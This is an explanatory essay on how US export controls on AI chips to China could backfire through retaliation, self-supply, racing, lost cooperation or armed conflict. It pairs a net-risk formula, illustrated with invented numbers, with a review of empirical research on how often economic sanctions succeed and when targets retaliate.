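# When Restricting AI Chips Backfires: Retaliation, Racing and Lost Cooperation

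## What are compute restrictions, and how could they backfire?

Compute restrictions are rules that limit who may obtain advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and who may use the chips remotely. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022, chiefly for military and economic reasons. Some researchers and officials also see them as a way to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as humans losing control of systems far more capable than themselves, or a nuclear war that competition over AI helps cause.

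Sanctions researchers call the state or coalition that imposes a restriction the "sender" and the state it is aimed at the "target". A target can respond by retaliating, building its own chip supply, speeding up its AI work, leaving talks or, at the extreme, using military force. A restriction backfires if these responses add more risk of catastrophe than the restriction removes.

### Why AI depends on so few suppliers

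An AI model learns by repeatedly adjusting a huge number of internal values, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. AI chips do this arithmetic in parallel, at a speed and scale that ordinary processors cannot match. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the largest AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia's H100, one of the best known, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. At the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending.

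Very few companies supply AI chips and the parts and machines needed to make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the chips behind more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity but does not make them. TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designed it, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that is a chip's most expensive component. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. The main bottlenecks can shift from year to year, and in 2025 they were memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers that year used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of its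 advanced processor dies.

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that one state controls and others cannot quickly replace. Although the United States does not own the factories in Taiwan or the Netherlands, its export rules also cover many foreign goods that depend on American technology, and several allies have their own controls. Chokepoints give a state leverage, which is the ability to influence another state by harming it or withholding a benefit.

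Chips are also easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons: outsiders can detect the buildings and power that a large training run needs, sellers can withhold chips, and anyone can count arithmetic operations. Algorithms and data are harder to detect, withhold or count. But the advantage of regulating chips is shrinking. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, and Huawei, China's main chip designer, already has a separate manufacturing chain that produced roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

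### What governments restrict, or might

Controls on chips are the most direct kind. A company needs a government licence to ship a chip above a set performance level, and the licence can carry conditions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, sets such conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further and make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised locations.

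Controls on chipmaking equipment work a step earlier, by limiting the target's ability to make its own chips. The United States and several allies restrict exports of lithography machines and of components, such as high-bandwidth memory, that China has trouble producing.

A company can also use chips it does not own by renting time in somebody else's data centre, and remote-access rules are meant to prevent this. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across linked data centres, so an operator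 cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites. The rule still applies after the chips are supplied, so a data centre that later changes its customers can come under it.

Treaty caps exist only as proposals and would bind every member, including the sender. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and to monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. That ceiling is strict compared with the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10<sup>25</sup>. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones, admit inspectors to data centres and pressure non-members with sanctions and visa bans.

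American policy has moved back and forth among these tools. The government introduced the first broad chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In 2025 it dropped a plan for worldwide licensing, and that December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China for a 25% fee. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called the decision a sell-out of national security. The remote-access rule came eleven months after Trump's announcement.

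### Four aims

People defend the same restriction for quite different reasons, and a restriction that serves one aim can defeat another.

Denial means preventing the target from getting a capability. It can succeed without changing the target's policy, as long as the chips do not arrive, but in practice many do. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

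A sender may want only a delay, so that it has time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to do extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes the leading country wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Their objection seems right, because a delay does nothing for safety research if the sender uses it to build faster.

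A third aim is bargaining, a form of coercion in which a state tries to make its target change a policy. The reasoning is that a state that expects to lose a race has much more reason to accept a mutual pause than one with equal access to chips. This works only if the state imposing the restriction is willing to lift it in exchange for the deal, and a state determined to deny its target chips will not be. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is sceptical of delay as well, and argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI or gain time for the United States, for reasons beyond smuggling.

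Finally, states could use restrictions to enforce an agreement they have already made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one version, in which members keep a shared list of controlled countries and an international authority must license any chip sale to them. Unlike a unilateral ban, this arrangement would have its members' consent in advance. But the paper also says that the arrangement looks hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

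### Five routes to a worse outcome

Retaliation is the most obvious way compute restrictions could backfire. Targets often have counter-leverage, the ability to harm the sender in return, for example by withholding minerals that the sender's factories need. Most of the harm is indirect, because a trade dispute is not itself a catastrophe but can lead to escalation, a response that makes the dispute more severe or carries it into a new field, such as from trade to military force.

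Restrictions can also backfire more slowly, by giving the target more reason to pay for its own chip factories. Once those factories work, neither the sender's licences nor a treaty that relies on tracking TSMC's output will cover them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits that any such regime rewards smuggling, domestic supply chains and methods that need less compute. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues with a similar result: very strict controls can speed up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let evasion persist. Countries that aren't targets may also look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how a US export directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two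 most advanced models worldwide, cutting off users in allied countries without warning. The directive concerned models, not chips, but depending on foreign chips carries a similar risk.

Racing means developing AI faster at the expense of safety, for fear that a rival will get there first. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would shorten the time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and tempt developers to loosen restraints. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Their argument is about racing in general, so a critic of chip controls also has to show that the controls cause the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, even four years after the first broad controls, but they fear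 that it may come to feel compelled to.

Cooperation could suffer even without a race. Governments need some contact and trust to share research on keeping AI systems under control, or to agree on limits. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even where more ambitious treaties fail, because it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first will know how to align it. A restriction that sours relations puts this cooperation at risk. The bargaining argument, however, is that pressure brings the target to the negotiating table, so whether restrictions hurt or help cooperation is open to dispute.

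Armed conflict is the least likely way for restrictions to backfire, and the worst. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and a government that believed superintelligence was close might consider attacking the other side's data centres. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power attacking the other over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the risk because it is at the centre of the chip supply and is also the most likely place for a war between China and the United States.

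### Adding up the risk

A simple sum puts these effects on one scale. Let *D* be the direct reduction in the probability of catastrophe, that is, what the restriction would achieve if nobody reacted. For each route *i*, let Δ*p<sub>i</sub>* be the amount by which the restriction raises the probability of that response, and let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the amount by which the response, if it happens, raises the probability of catastrophe. The net reduction in risk, *N*, is then

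$$N = D - \sum_i \Delta p_i \, h_i$$

When *N* is positive the restriction makes the world safer, and when it is negative the restriction has backfired.

Δ*p* covers only what the restriction adds, so whatever China would have done anyway to build its own chip industry does not count against the controls. The routes also overlap. If retaliation grows into a war, the harm of the war belongs only in the row for armed conflict, so that it isn't counted twice.

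Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose a restriction delays the target by four years, and each year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Then *D* is 2.0 points. Suppose the responses look like this:

| Route | Added probability | Harm if it happens (points) | Added risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Self-supply | 30% | 2 | 0.60 |
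| Racing | 10% | 4 | 0.40 |
| Lost cooperation | 15% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Armed conflict | 1% | 20 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 1.70 |

The restriction still helps, by 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 points. It stops helping when *D* falls to 1.7 points, which is a delay of 3.4 years at half a point per year. If smuggling and home production cut the delay to three years, *D* is 1.5 and the world ends up 0.2 points worse off. The sender then benefits less, but the target may be just as angry as before.

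Even with the full four-year delay, the gain also disappears if the added probability of racing rises from 10% to 17.5%, or if the added probability of armed conflict rises from 1% to 2.5%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war to within 1.5 percentage points, so two careful people could fill in this table honestly and still disagree about whether to impose the restriction.

*D* depends on the sender's aim. If the sender wants a bargain, *D* is the added chance of a deal multiplied by the risk the deal would remove. For example, if the restriction adds a 20% chance of a deal that would remove 5 points of risk, *D* is 1 point. The sender can't add this to the full value of the delay, because it may have to lift the restriction if the deal succeeds.

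How long a restriction delays its target depends mostly on how soon the target finds a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a related question, whether a company should release a powerful AI model for anyone to download. In the model, each actor finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years, and withholding delays only actors who have no other way to get the capability. In the simplest version, if there is a break-even point, it is a single rate of substitution by adversaries, above which open release does better than control. The invented restriction above also has a break-even point, at a wait of 3.4 years, or a rate of about 0.29 per year. If the target would replace the missing chips faster than that, the sender would do better not to impose the restriction.

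## How often do economic restrictions change a state's behaviour?

If a government restricts chips to win concessions, the restriction's value depends on how likely the target is to give in. Published estimates of how often sanctions work range from about 5% to 56%. Researchers disagree about some of the history, but most of the gap comes from differences in what they count as a success and which cases they include.

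### Two counts of the same cases

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the first large statistical study of sanctions in 1985 and updated it in 1990. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, describes their method. They gathered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and gave each two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a case needed at least a 3 on both. Forty cases met this threshold, and they reported a success rate of 34%.

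A contribution score of 3 means the sanction made only a "modest" contribution, so a case could count as a success even if military force produced much of the result. Pape re-examined the 40 successes with a stricter test, and five passed. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed the sanction, and there had to be no more credible explanation for the concession.

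| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| A commercial dispute, not a political sanction | 6 |
| The evidence cannot settle it | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

The 18 cases involving force account for most of the drop. White rule in Rhodesia, for example, ended in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions, which Hufbauer's team counted as a success. Pape replies that the sanctions had little effect on the economy for the first ten years, and that the government sought a settlement only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese military aid. The commercial disputes account for much less of the drop, since Pape finds no more than nine successes even when they are included.

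Pape also removes 30 of the 115 cases because he classes them as double counts, trade disputes, strategic embargoes or wartime measures. That leaves 5 successes in 85, or 6%. He also quotes "less than 5 percent", which comes from dividing by the original 115. Most of the five successes were over small matters. In one, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, and in another, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel.

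Pape is right that sanctions shouldn't get credit for a military victory. But he rechecked only the claimed successes, so the number of successes could only fall. His rule for mixed cases also favours military explanations. If a target conceded long after sanctions began but shortly after a military threat, he credits the threat unless the target's own leaders said otherwise. His 6% is best read as a low estimate of how often sanctions win a political dispute on their own.

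### Adding the threats

Both counts leave out nearly all the cases in which a sender only threatened restrictions. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe TIES, a much larger dataset that includes them. Their team searched news archives and indexes for words such as "embargo" and "asset freeze", then researched and summarised each possible case. Coders filled in the variables from these summaries. A case begins when a sender threatens or imposes a restriction and demands a change in the target's behaviour. It ends when the target satisfies the sender, or when the sender lifts the sanction or drops the threat. Coders treat a threat as dropped if a year passes with no mention of it in the news.

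Of the 1,412 cases in TIES, senders imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in 567. Nearly half of the cases (672) are pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. The coders could establish a final outcome for 1,024 cases, and the success rate depends on how one treats the other 388.

| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
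|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| The coders rate the outcome as better for the sender than for the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The lower percentages count every unfinished or unknown case as a failure, which is harsh. The higher ones assume these cases would have turned out like the rest, which is probably generous.

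The broad definition is also generous, because it counts settlements in which the sender gives something up too. It is arguably the right one for AI safety, since a mutual limit on AI development would be a negotiated settlement. None of the three definitions excludes cases in which force, or something else, produced the result. TIES therefore doesn't refute Pape, because it measures how often senders get what they ask for, while he tried to measure how often sanctions are the reason.

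### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

Sanctions cost both sides trade, so both have a reason to settle before they start. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that this distorts the evidence. It is an example of a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we observe are not a random sample. It works like this:

1. The sender threatens to cut off some trade unless the target meets a demand.
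2. A target that would rather yield than bear the cost, and that believes the threat, yields at once. The sender imposes nothing, and outsiders may never hear of the episode.
3. A target that would rather bear the cost holds out. So do some weaker targets that hope the sender is bluffing.
4. The sender imposes sanctions on the targets that held out, most of which are the stubborn ones.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets, and 60 of them would rather yield than suffer the sanctions. Fifty of these yield immediately, while ten hold out because they bet that the sender is bluffing. The sender then imposes sanctions on the other 50 targets, and those ten give in. Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20%, although the policy worked 60% of the time.

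If both sides knew everything and could divide the disputed issue however they liked, the sender would never need to impose sanctions. In models, sanctions can occur when the sides are unsure of each other's resolve, when the issue is all-or-nothing, or when there is a commitment problem, meaning that one side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once its power has grown.

Drezner tested the argument on 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, which he chose because threats in these disputes leave a public record. He counted a success when the target made significant concessions and carried them out. Targets conceded in 66.7% of the cases that ended with a threat, compared with 41.7% of those in which the United States imposed sanctions.

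Morgan and Kobayashi's *Talking to the Hand* (2021) seems to find the opposite. It examines 625 threats from TIES and counts partial or full acquiescence as success. The threat alone worked in 21.4% of cases, and sanctions worked in 32.6% of the cases in which senders imposed them.

Much of this conflict comes from the denominators. Drezner divides the successful threats by the cases that never reached sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi divide them by all threats, including those that failed and led to sanctions. Both papers give enough counts to work out every rate for both sets of cases:

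| | Drezner's 195 cases | Morgan and Kobayashi's 625 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threat worked, as a share of all threats | 46% | 21% |
| Threat worked, as a share of cases that never reached sanctions | 67% | 39% |
| Sanctions worked, as a share of cases that reached them | 42% | 33% |
| Target yielded at either stage, as a share of all threats | 59% | 36% |

The last two rows show that looking only at imposed sanctions understates the success rate of the whole policy by 17 percentage points in Drezner's cases, but by only 4 in the broader set. The selection effect is probably real, but sanctions are still not a reliable tool even after allowing for it. Drezner admits that there may also be some distortion in the other direction, because senders may not threaten targets they expect to refuse.

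Morgan and Kobayashi also doubt the usual explanation for why threats work. If the two sides were bargaining as the standard models describe, a threat should succeed more often when the issue matters more to the sender. In their main test it succeeded less often, and the models' other predictions did little better. They suggest that the models misrepresent the costs. A government passes a law restricting trade, and companies then obey it, evade it or find new partners. Most of the cost comes early, while companies adjust. Once they have signed contracts with other suppliers, lifting the sanction gives the target little, so the sender has little left to bargain with.

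They have not yet tested this conjecture, but the timing in other work fits it. In the eight cases that Pape counts as clear successes or as undecided, targets took an average of 14 months to give in. The first broad chip controls are now more than four years old.

### What makes success more likely

Researchers have proposed many predictors of whether sanctions succeed, including democracy in the sender or the target, the sender's record of carrying out threats and the number of demands it makes. These findings often depend on which other variables are in the statistical model. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) therefore systematically varied the model, using TIES data, to see which relationships held. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions were robustly associated with success, both for threats and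 for imposed sanctions.

The result on costs is consistent with *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021), which found that threats work better as the expected cost to the target rises. Pape found no significant link between a target's economic losses and its concessions, but he had only 85 cases with five clear successes, which is too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. His evidence does show that severe costs do not guarantee concessions, as Iraq lost 48% of its national product in the 1990s and did not give way.

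International institutions seem to help by coordinating senders and discouraging members from quietly trading with the target. In TIES, on the strict definition and among cases with a known outcome, sanctions by several states succeeded 51% of the time, against 31% for a single state. But *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury 1998), a reanalysis of the Hufbauer data, found that cooperation among senders made success less likely when no international organisation was involved. Selection may again explain part of this pattern, since institutions are more likely to act against a state that is already isolated.

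The American chip controls lack one of the two robust advantages because no international institution runs them. An agreement whose members jointly license chip sales would have that advantage.

### Why rivals concede least

The average success rate also obscures a difference between allies and rivals. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argues that rivals are the quickest to sanction each other and the slowest to concede, both because states that expect to clash again care about how today's dispute will affect the next one.

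A target that expects further disputes with the sender loses more by conceding, because it gives up what the sender demanded and also enters the next dispute with fewer assets and a reputation for backing down. The same expectation makes sanctions more attractive to the sender, which cares about its position relative to the target and may accept a loss if the target loses slightly more. A sender allied with the target has less reason to think this way, so it threatens sanctions only when the target stands to lose far more than it does. The allied target has less to fear from future disputes, so it concedes to avoid the immediate loss.

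| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions would cost the target much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Sanctions would cost the target only slightly more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Drezner illustrates this with Iraq and Israel. Iraq kept Kuwait despite worldwide sanctions until an army drove it out. In 1991, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building. The Israeli prime minister refused to stop and lost the next election, and his successor agreed to freeze new settlements. These cases don't test the idea, because Israel's concession came only after a change of government.

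Drezner (1998) reported strong statistical support for his theory in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*. Later evidence is more mixed. Morgan and Kobayashi measured how close two states are politically by the similarity of their alliances. States with dissimilar alliances did threaten each other more often, as Drezner predicts. But similarity made no significant difference to whether a threat worked, and once senders had imposed sanctions, targets with similar alliances were *less* likely to yield in the models that included this measure.

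Selection could explain that last result, because a friendly state that was ever going to yield would usually have done so when sanctions were threatened. This fits Walentek and colleagues' finding that threats work better than imposed sanctions when the two states have close diplomatic ties. The claim that rivals sanction each other more is well supported, while the claim that they concede less is plausible but less certain.

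A newer model gives another reason to expect sanctions between rivals. *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* (2024), by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, models a dispute between two governments over two periods. Neither government uses sanctions in the last period, when settling is always better for both, but one may use them earlier if it expects to gain a stronger bargaining position. A government that thinks AI will decide the future balance of power has this motive, and its target has a matching motive to refuse its demands.

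### Does this apply to denial?

Chip controls may not be meant to win any concession. Pape distinguishes sanctions from strategic embargoes, which withhold critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military. These embargoes aren't coercive, because the target can do nothing to get them lifted. TIES omits restrictions that come without a demand, and Pape removed strategic embargoes from his count, so neither 6% nor 27% is an estimate of how often such embargoes work.

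The same restriction can achieve one aim and fail at the other. Pape judges that the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War weakened the German army but failed to make Germans press their government to surrender. Denial should be judged by what the target can still build or do, which for chips means how much compute the target has and how it uses that compute.

Some of the research on coercion also applies to denial. Denial too depends on companies obeying the law, and the adjustment that Morgan and Kobayashi describe harms it even more, because denial has to keep working for as long as the capability matters, while a sender that wants a concession may win one before the target finds new suppliers.

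A threat can win a concession at little cost when the aim is coercion, but when the aim is denial, it mainly warns the target. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that companies facing possible sanctions may stockpile materials and line up other suppliers, especially after a threat. A government that hints at chip controls for months in the hope of a bargain may therefore make them less effective at denying the target chips.

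When a sender offers to relax its controls in exchange for a deal, the record on coercion applies directly. The hypothetical deal in the previous section would remove 5 points of catastrophic risk if the target agreed to it. Attempting to bargain for it would remove an expected 0.3 points at Pape's 6% success rate, 1.4 at the strict TIES rate of 27%, and 2.8 at the most generous rate of 56%. Even if the success rate is right, each estimate is probably too high, because some targets would have made the concession without pressure. The estimates also leave out the harm from countersanctions, the restrictions that a target adopts in response.

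The low end looks more realistic for the United States and China because they are rivals. Pape also expects sanctions to work best on minor issues that don't affect a target's security or wealth, and a limit on advanced AI would affect both.

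## When do restricted states hit back?

Most states that face economic restrictions do not respond with restrictions of their own. In data that end around 2010, targets threatened or took economic measures against the restricting state in about 8% of the years when its restriction was in force, compared with about 4% of other years. Retaliation is more likely when the target has the larger economy and less likely when an international organisation backs the restriction. These averages are a poor guide to the United States and China because the data do not account for chokepoints, predate most of China's tools for retaliation and come largely from ordinary trade disputes.

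### What a target gains and loses by retaliating

Retaliating usually means giving up trade, so a target that retaliates adds to its own losses. *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict* (Mertens, 2022) explains the choice to retaliate with four payoffs: the economic effect, the disputed policy, deterrence and legitimacy.

Retaliation usually hurts the restricted state's economy as a whole but benefits some people in it. When Russia restricted Western food imports in 2014, consumers bore the cost and local business elites profited. Park (2025), in *Sanctions and Countermeasures*, argues that Russia's countermeasures, which grew to include nationalising foreign assets, created new weaknesses in its own economy. The state that imposed the original restrictions may also respond with more.

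Retaliation may persuade the state that imposed the disputed policy to back down, or it may wreck a deal that would have benefited both sides. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) suggests China may have gained leverage by retaliating against American tariffs in 2025, although President Trump had warned that he would punish any state that did so.

A restricted state that hits back may deter the next restriction, whether from the same sender or from another state that is watching. Deterrence matters most between rivals. Gong (2026), in *China's Use of Economic Punishment*, expects China to keep accepting losses to punish other states for as long as the punishment remains a credible signal. An article in Lawfare adds that China can send part of this signal with little loss to itself by writing countermeasures into law. The public then expects the government to carry out its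 threats, which makes them more believable.

Concerns about legitimacy mainly discourage retaliation. Other governments and the target's own citizens may see it as unjustified, especially if the original restriction had broad support.

If governments could foresee each other's moves and cared only about trade and the disputed policy, they would never retaliate. A government that foresaw effective retaliation would not impose the restriction, and a target that foresaw its retaliation would be ineffective would not bother. Retaliation happens anyway, partly because governments also care about their reputations and partly because they miscalculate. According to CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, the United States has often exploited China's chokepoints without fully anticipating how China might retaliate.

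The relative size of the two economies affects how long each side can sustain the dispute. Mertens assumes that targets usually retaliate in proportion, so that both sides lose similar amounts of money. The same loss hurts a small economy more than a large one, so a large target can keep retaliating for longer than a small one.

### Which targets retaliate?

*Coercive Diplomacy and Economic Sanctions Reciprocity* (Peksen and Jeong, 2021) is the first large statistical study of when sanctioned states retaliate. Using the TIES dataset, Peksen and Jeong counted as retaliation any sanctions the target adopted against the sender while the sender's own were still in place. Targets retaliated more often if they were richer, less democratic or more dependent on trade with the sender. They also retaliated more often against poorer senders and over less important issues.

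Three of these findings point towards retaliation by China, because it has a large economy, is undemocratic and trades heavily with the United States. The other two point away from it, because the United States is not poor and advanced AI is not a minor issue.

Peksen and Jeong found no significant evidence that severe sanctions draw more retaliation than mild ones, so a government can't assume that keeping a chip control narrow will prevent retaliation. Severity may still affect how hard the target hits back, which their analysis did not measure. They also found that a sanction's effect on the chance of retaliation starts to fade only after about ten years, which is longer than the chip controls have existed.

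Comparing different pairs of states in this way overstates retaliation. States that trade a lot also quarrel a lot, so some of what looks like retaliation would have happened without the first sanction. For example, the United States and the European Union have had trade disputes for decades, so an American tariff followed by a European one may come from two separate disputes.

### Separating retaliation from ordinary conflict

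Mertens's draft deals with this problem by comparing each pair of states with itself over time. Mertens gave each sender in a joint action its own entry, which turned the 1,412 TIES cases into 2,007 sender-target episodes. Each episode covers eleven years, from five years before the sender's first measure to five years after. For each year, the data show whether the target was threatening or imposing economic measures against the sender.

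The method, called difference-in-differences, has two steps:

1. Compare years with and without the sender's restriction within the same episode. Targets had measures against the sender in 4.1% of years without one, and the restriction added another 4.1 percentage points, for a total of about 8%. Only the added part counts as retaliation.
2. Compare the size of that increase between different kinds of episode, such as those with weak and strong senders. A sender is weak here if its economy is smaller than the target's, counting the economies of a coalition together.

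Before the restriction, weak senders faced measures from the target in about 2–5% of years, and strong senders in about 3–4%. In the year it began and the year after, the rates were 13–17% for weak senders and 5–6% for strong ones. Taking the middle of each range, the difference between the two increases is

$$(15 - 3.5) - (5.5 - 3.5) = 9.5 \text{ points}$$

The full calculation uses every year in which the restriction was in force, and puts the difference at 7.2 points.

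Comparing a pair with itself removes the influence of anything constant over the eleven years, such as a shared border or a long rivalry, but not of things that change. If relations worsen for some other reason, each side may restrict trade with the other, and the second restriction will look like retaliation for the first. The method also assumes that weak and strong senders would have followed similar paths without the restriction. Their rates before the restriction don't diverge systematically, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

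### How much do backing and inducements help?

Mertens's full model estimates the effects of weakness, backing from an international organisation and inducements together. Each effect is a number of percentage points, so the yearly risk for any kind of sender is a sum. For a weak sender with neither backing nor an inducement, it is

$$4.2 + 4.1 + 11.1 = 19.4\%$$

The first number is the baseline, the second is the effect of having a restriction in force, and the third is the extra risk for a weak sender. Backing from an international organisation lowers the risk by 2.9 points for any sender and by a further 10.6 points for a weak one:

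$$19.4 - 2.9 - 10.6 = 5.9\%$$

An inducement also lowers the risk by 2.9 points for any sender, but the further reduction for a weak sender is 16.5 points:

$$19.4 - 2.9 - 16.5 = 0\%$$

| | Neither | Backing | Inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender weaker than target | 19.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Sender stronger than target | 8.3% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

These figures include threats as well as measures that targets imposed. When threats are excluded, the yearly risk without backing or an inducement is 10.1% for weak senders and 3.5% for strong ones.

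The zero estimate is not believable as a forecast, because fewer than 20 of the 4,836 yearly observations with a restriction in force and known GDP combine a weak sender with an inducement. The model also adds up effects without preventing the total from falling below zero, so a weak sender with both backing and an inducement would have an estimated risk of minus 13.5%.

"Inducement" also covers three different situations. One is a demand for environmental protection, on the reasoning that the target also gains from a cleaner environment. Another is the withdrawal of a benefit such as foreign aid, which the target can recover by complying. The third is a new offer in exchange for cooperation. Environmental demands reduced the risk by 7–8 points and withdrawn benefits by about 2. New offers also reduced it by about 2 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.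 When Mertens controlled for the subject of the dispute, the general effect of inducements nearly disappeared for strong senders.

A government that offered China chips in exchange for limits on AI would be either restoring a benefit it had withdrawn or making a new offer, and the evidence is weakest for these two kinds of inducement. If both countries came to see uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves, an agreement to limit it would look more like an environmental agreement. A control meant only to deny China chips offers no inducement.

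The evidence on international organisations is stronger. When they support a restriction, the target has reason to fear that other members may join in if it escalates. Their support can also make the restriction look more legitimate and retaliation look less legitimate. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion of sanctions on the United States over its labelling rules. The United States did not retaliate, although its economy was almost seven times as large as theirs combined.

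However, organisations may choose to back restrictions that were unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway. To allow for this, Mertens predicted each sender's backing from the number of organisations it belonged to, then estimated the effect of the predicted backing. The results barely changed. This method works only if membership affects retaliation through backing alone, but a sender that belongs to many organisations may be less likely to face retaliation for other reasons, such as having good relations with more states.

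### What holds up under other methods?

Mertens's later paper, *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, also uses the TIES data but defines countersanctions more strictly. It counts only sanctions that the target imposed within 365 days of the start of the sender's episode. Targets did so in 50 of the 1,273 episodes in which senders imposed sanctions, or 3.9%.

Weak senders that fear retaliation may threaten sanctions but not impose them, which creates a selection effect. The main method, a Heckman probit, addresses this by jointly estimating which threats lead to sanctions and which sanctions draw countersanctions. A simpler model that ignores the threats gives almost the same results, so this kind of selection does not seem to explain the results.

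The data can't account for threats that senders never made. Mertens thinks fear of retaliation probably helped stop the European Union from imposing sanctions on Russia over Syria in 2016. If senders avoid the targets most likely to hit back, the data will understate the risk for a sender that goes ahead anyway.

The later paper measures weakness by the ratio of the two economies instead of a yes or no. Without backing, the chance of countersanctions rises from 1.0% for a sender whose economy is more than a hundred times the size of the target's to 12.2% for one whose economy is less than a third the size. With backing, it rises only from 1.3% to 1.7%. Backing therefore helps weak senders a great deal, but very strong ones have almost no risk to reduce.

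Mertens again followed each pair over eleven years, this time counting only imposed measures. The baseline was 2.3% a year, and an imposed sanction added 2.6 points. A threat alone added 0.8 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is evidence that targets respond to the sanctions themselves, because souring relations should also have raised the rate in years with only threats.

| | Peksen and Jeong | Mertens, 2022 draft | Mertens, later paper |
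|---|---|---|---|
| Economically weak sender | More retaliation | More | More |
| Backing from an international organisation | Not tested | Less, especially for weak senders | Less, especially for weak senders |
| Inducement | Not tested | Less | Not tested in the same way |
| Target depends on trade with sender | More | No clear effect beyond the baseline | More in the main model, no clear effect in the check |
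| Democratic target | Less | Not tested | No clear effect in the main model, more in the check |

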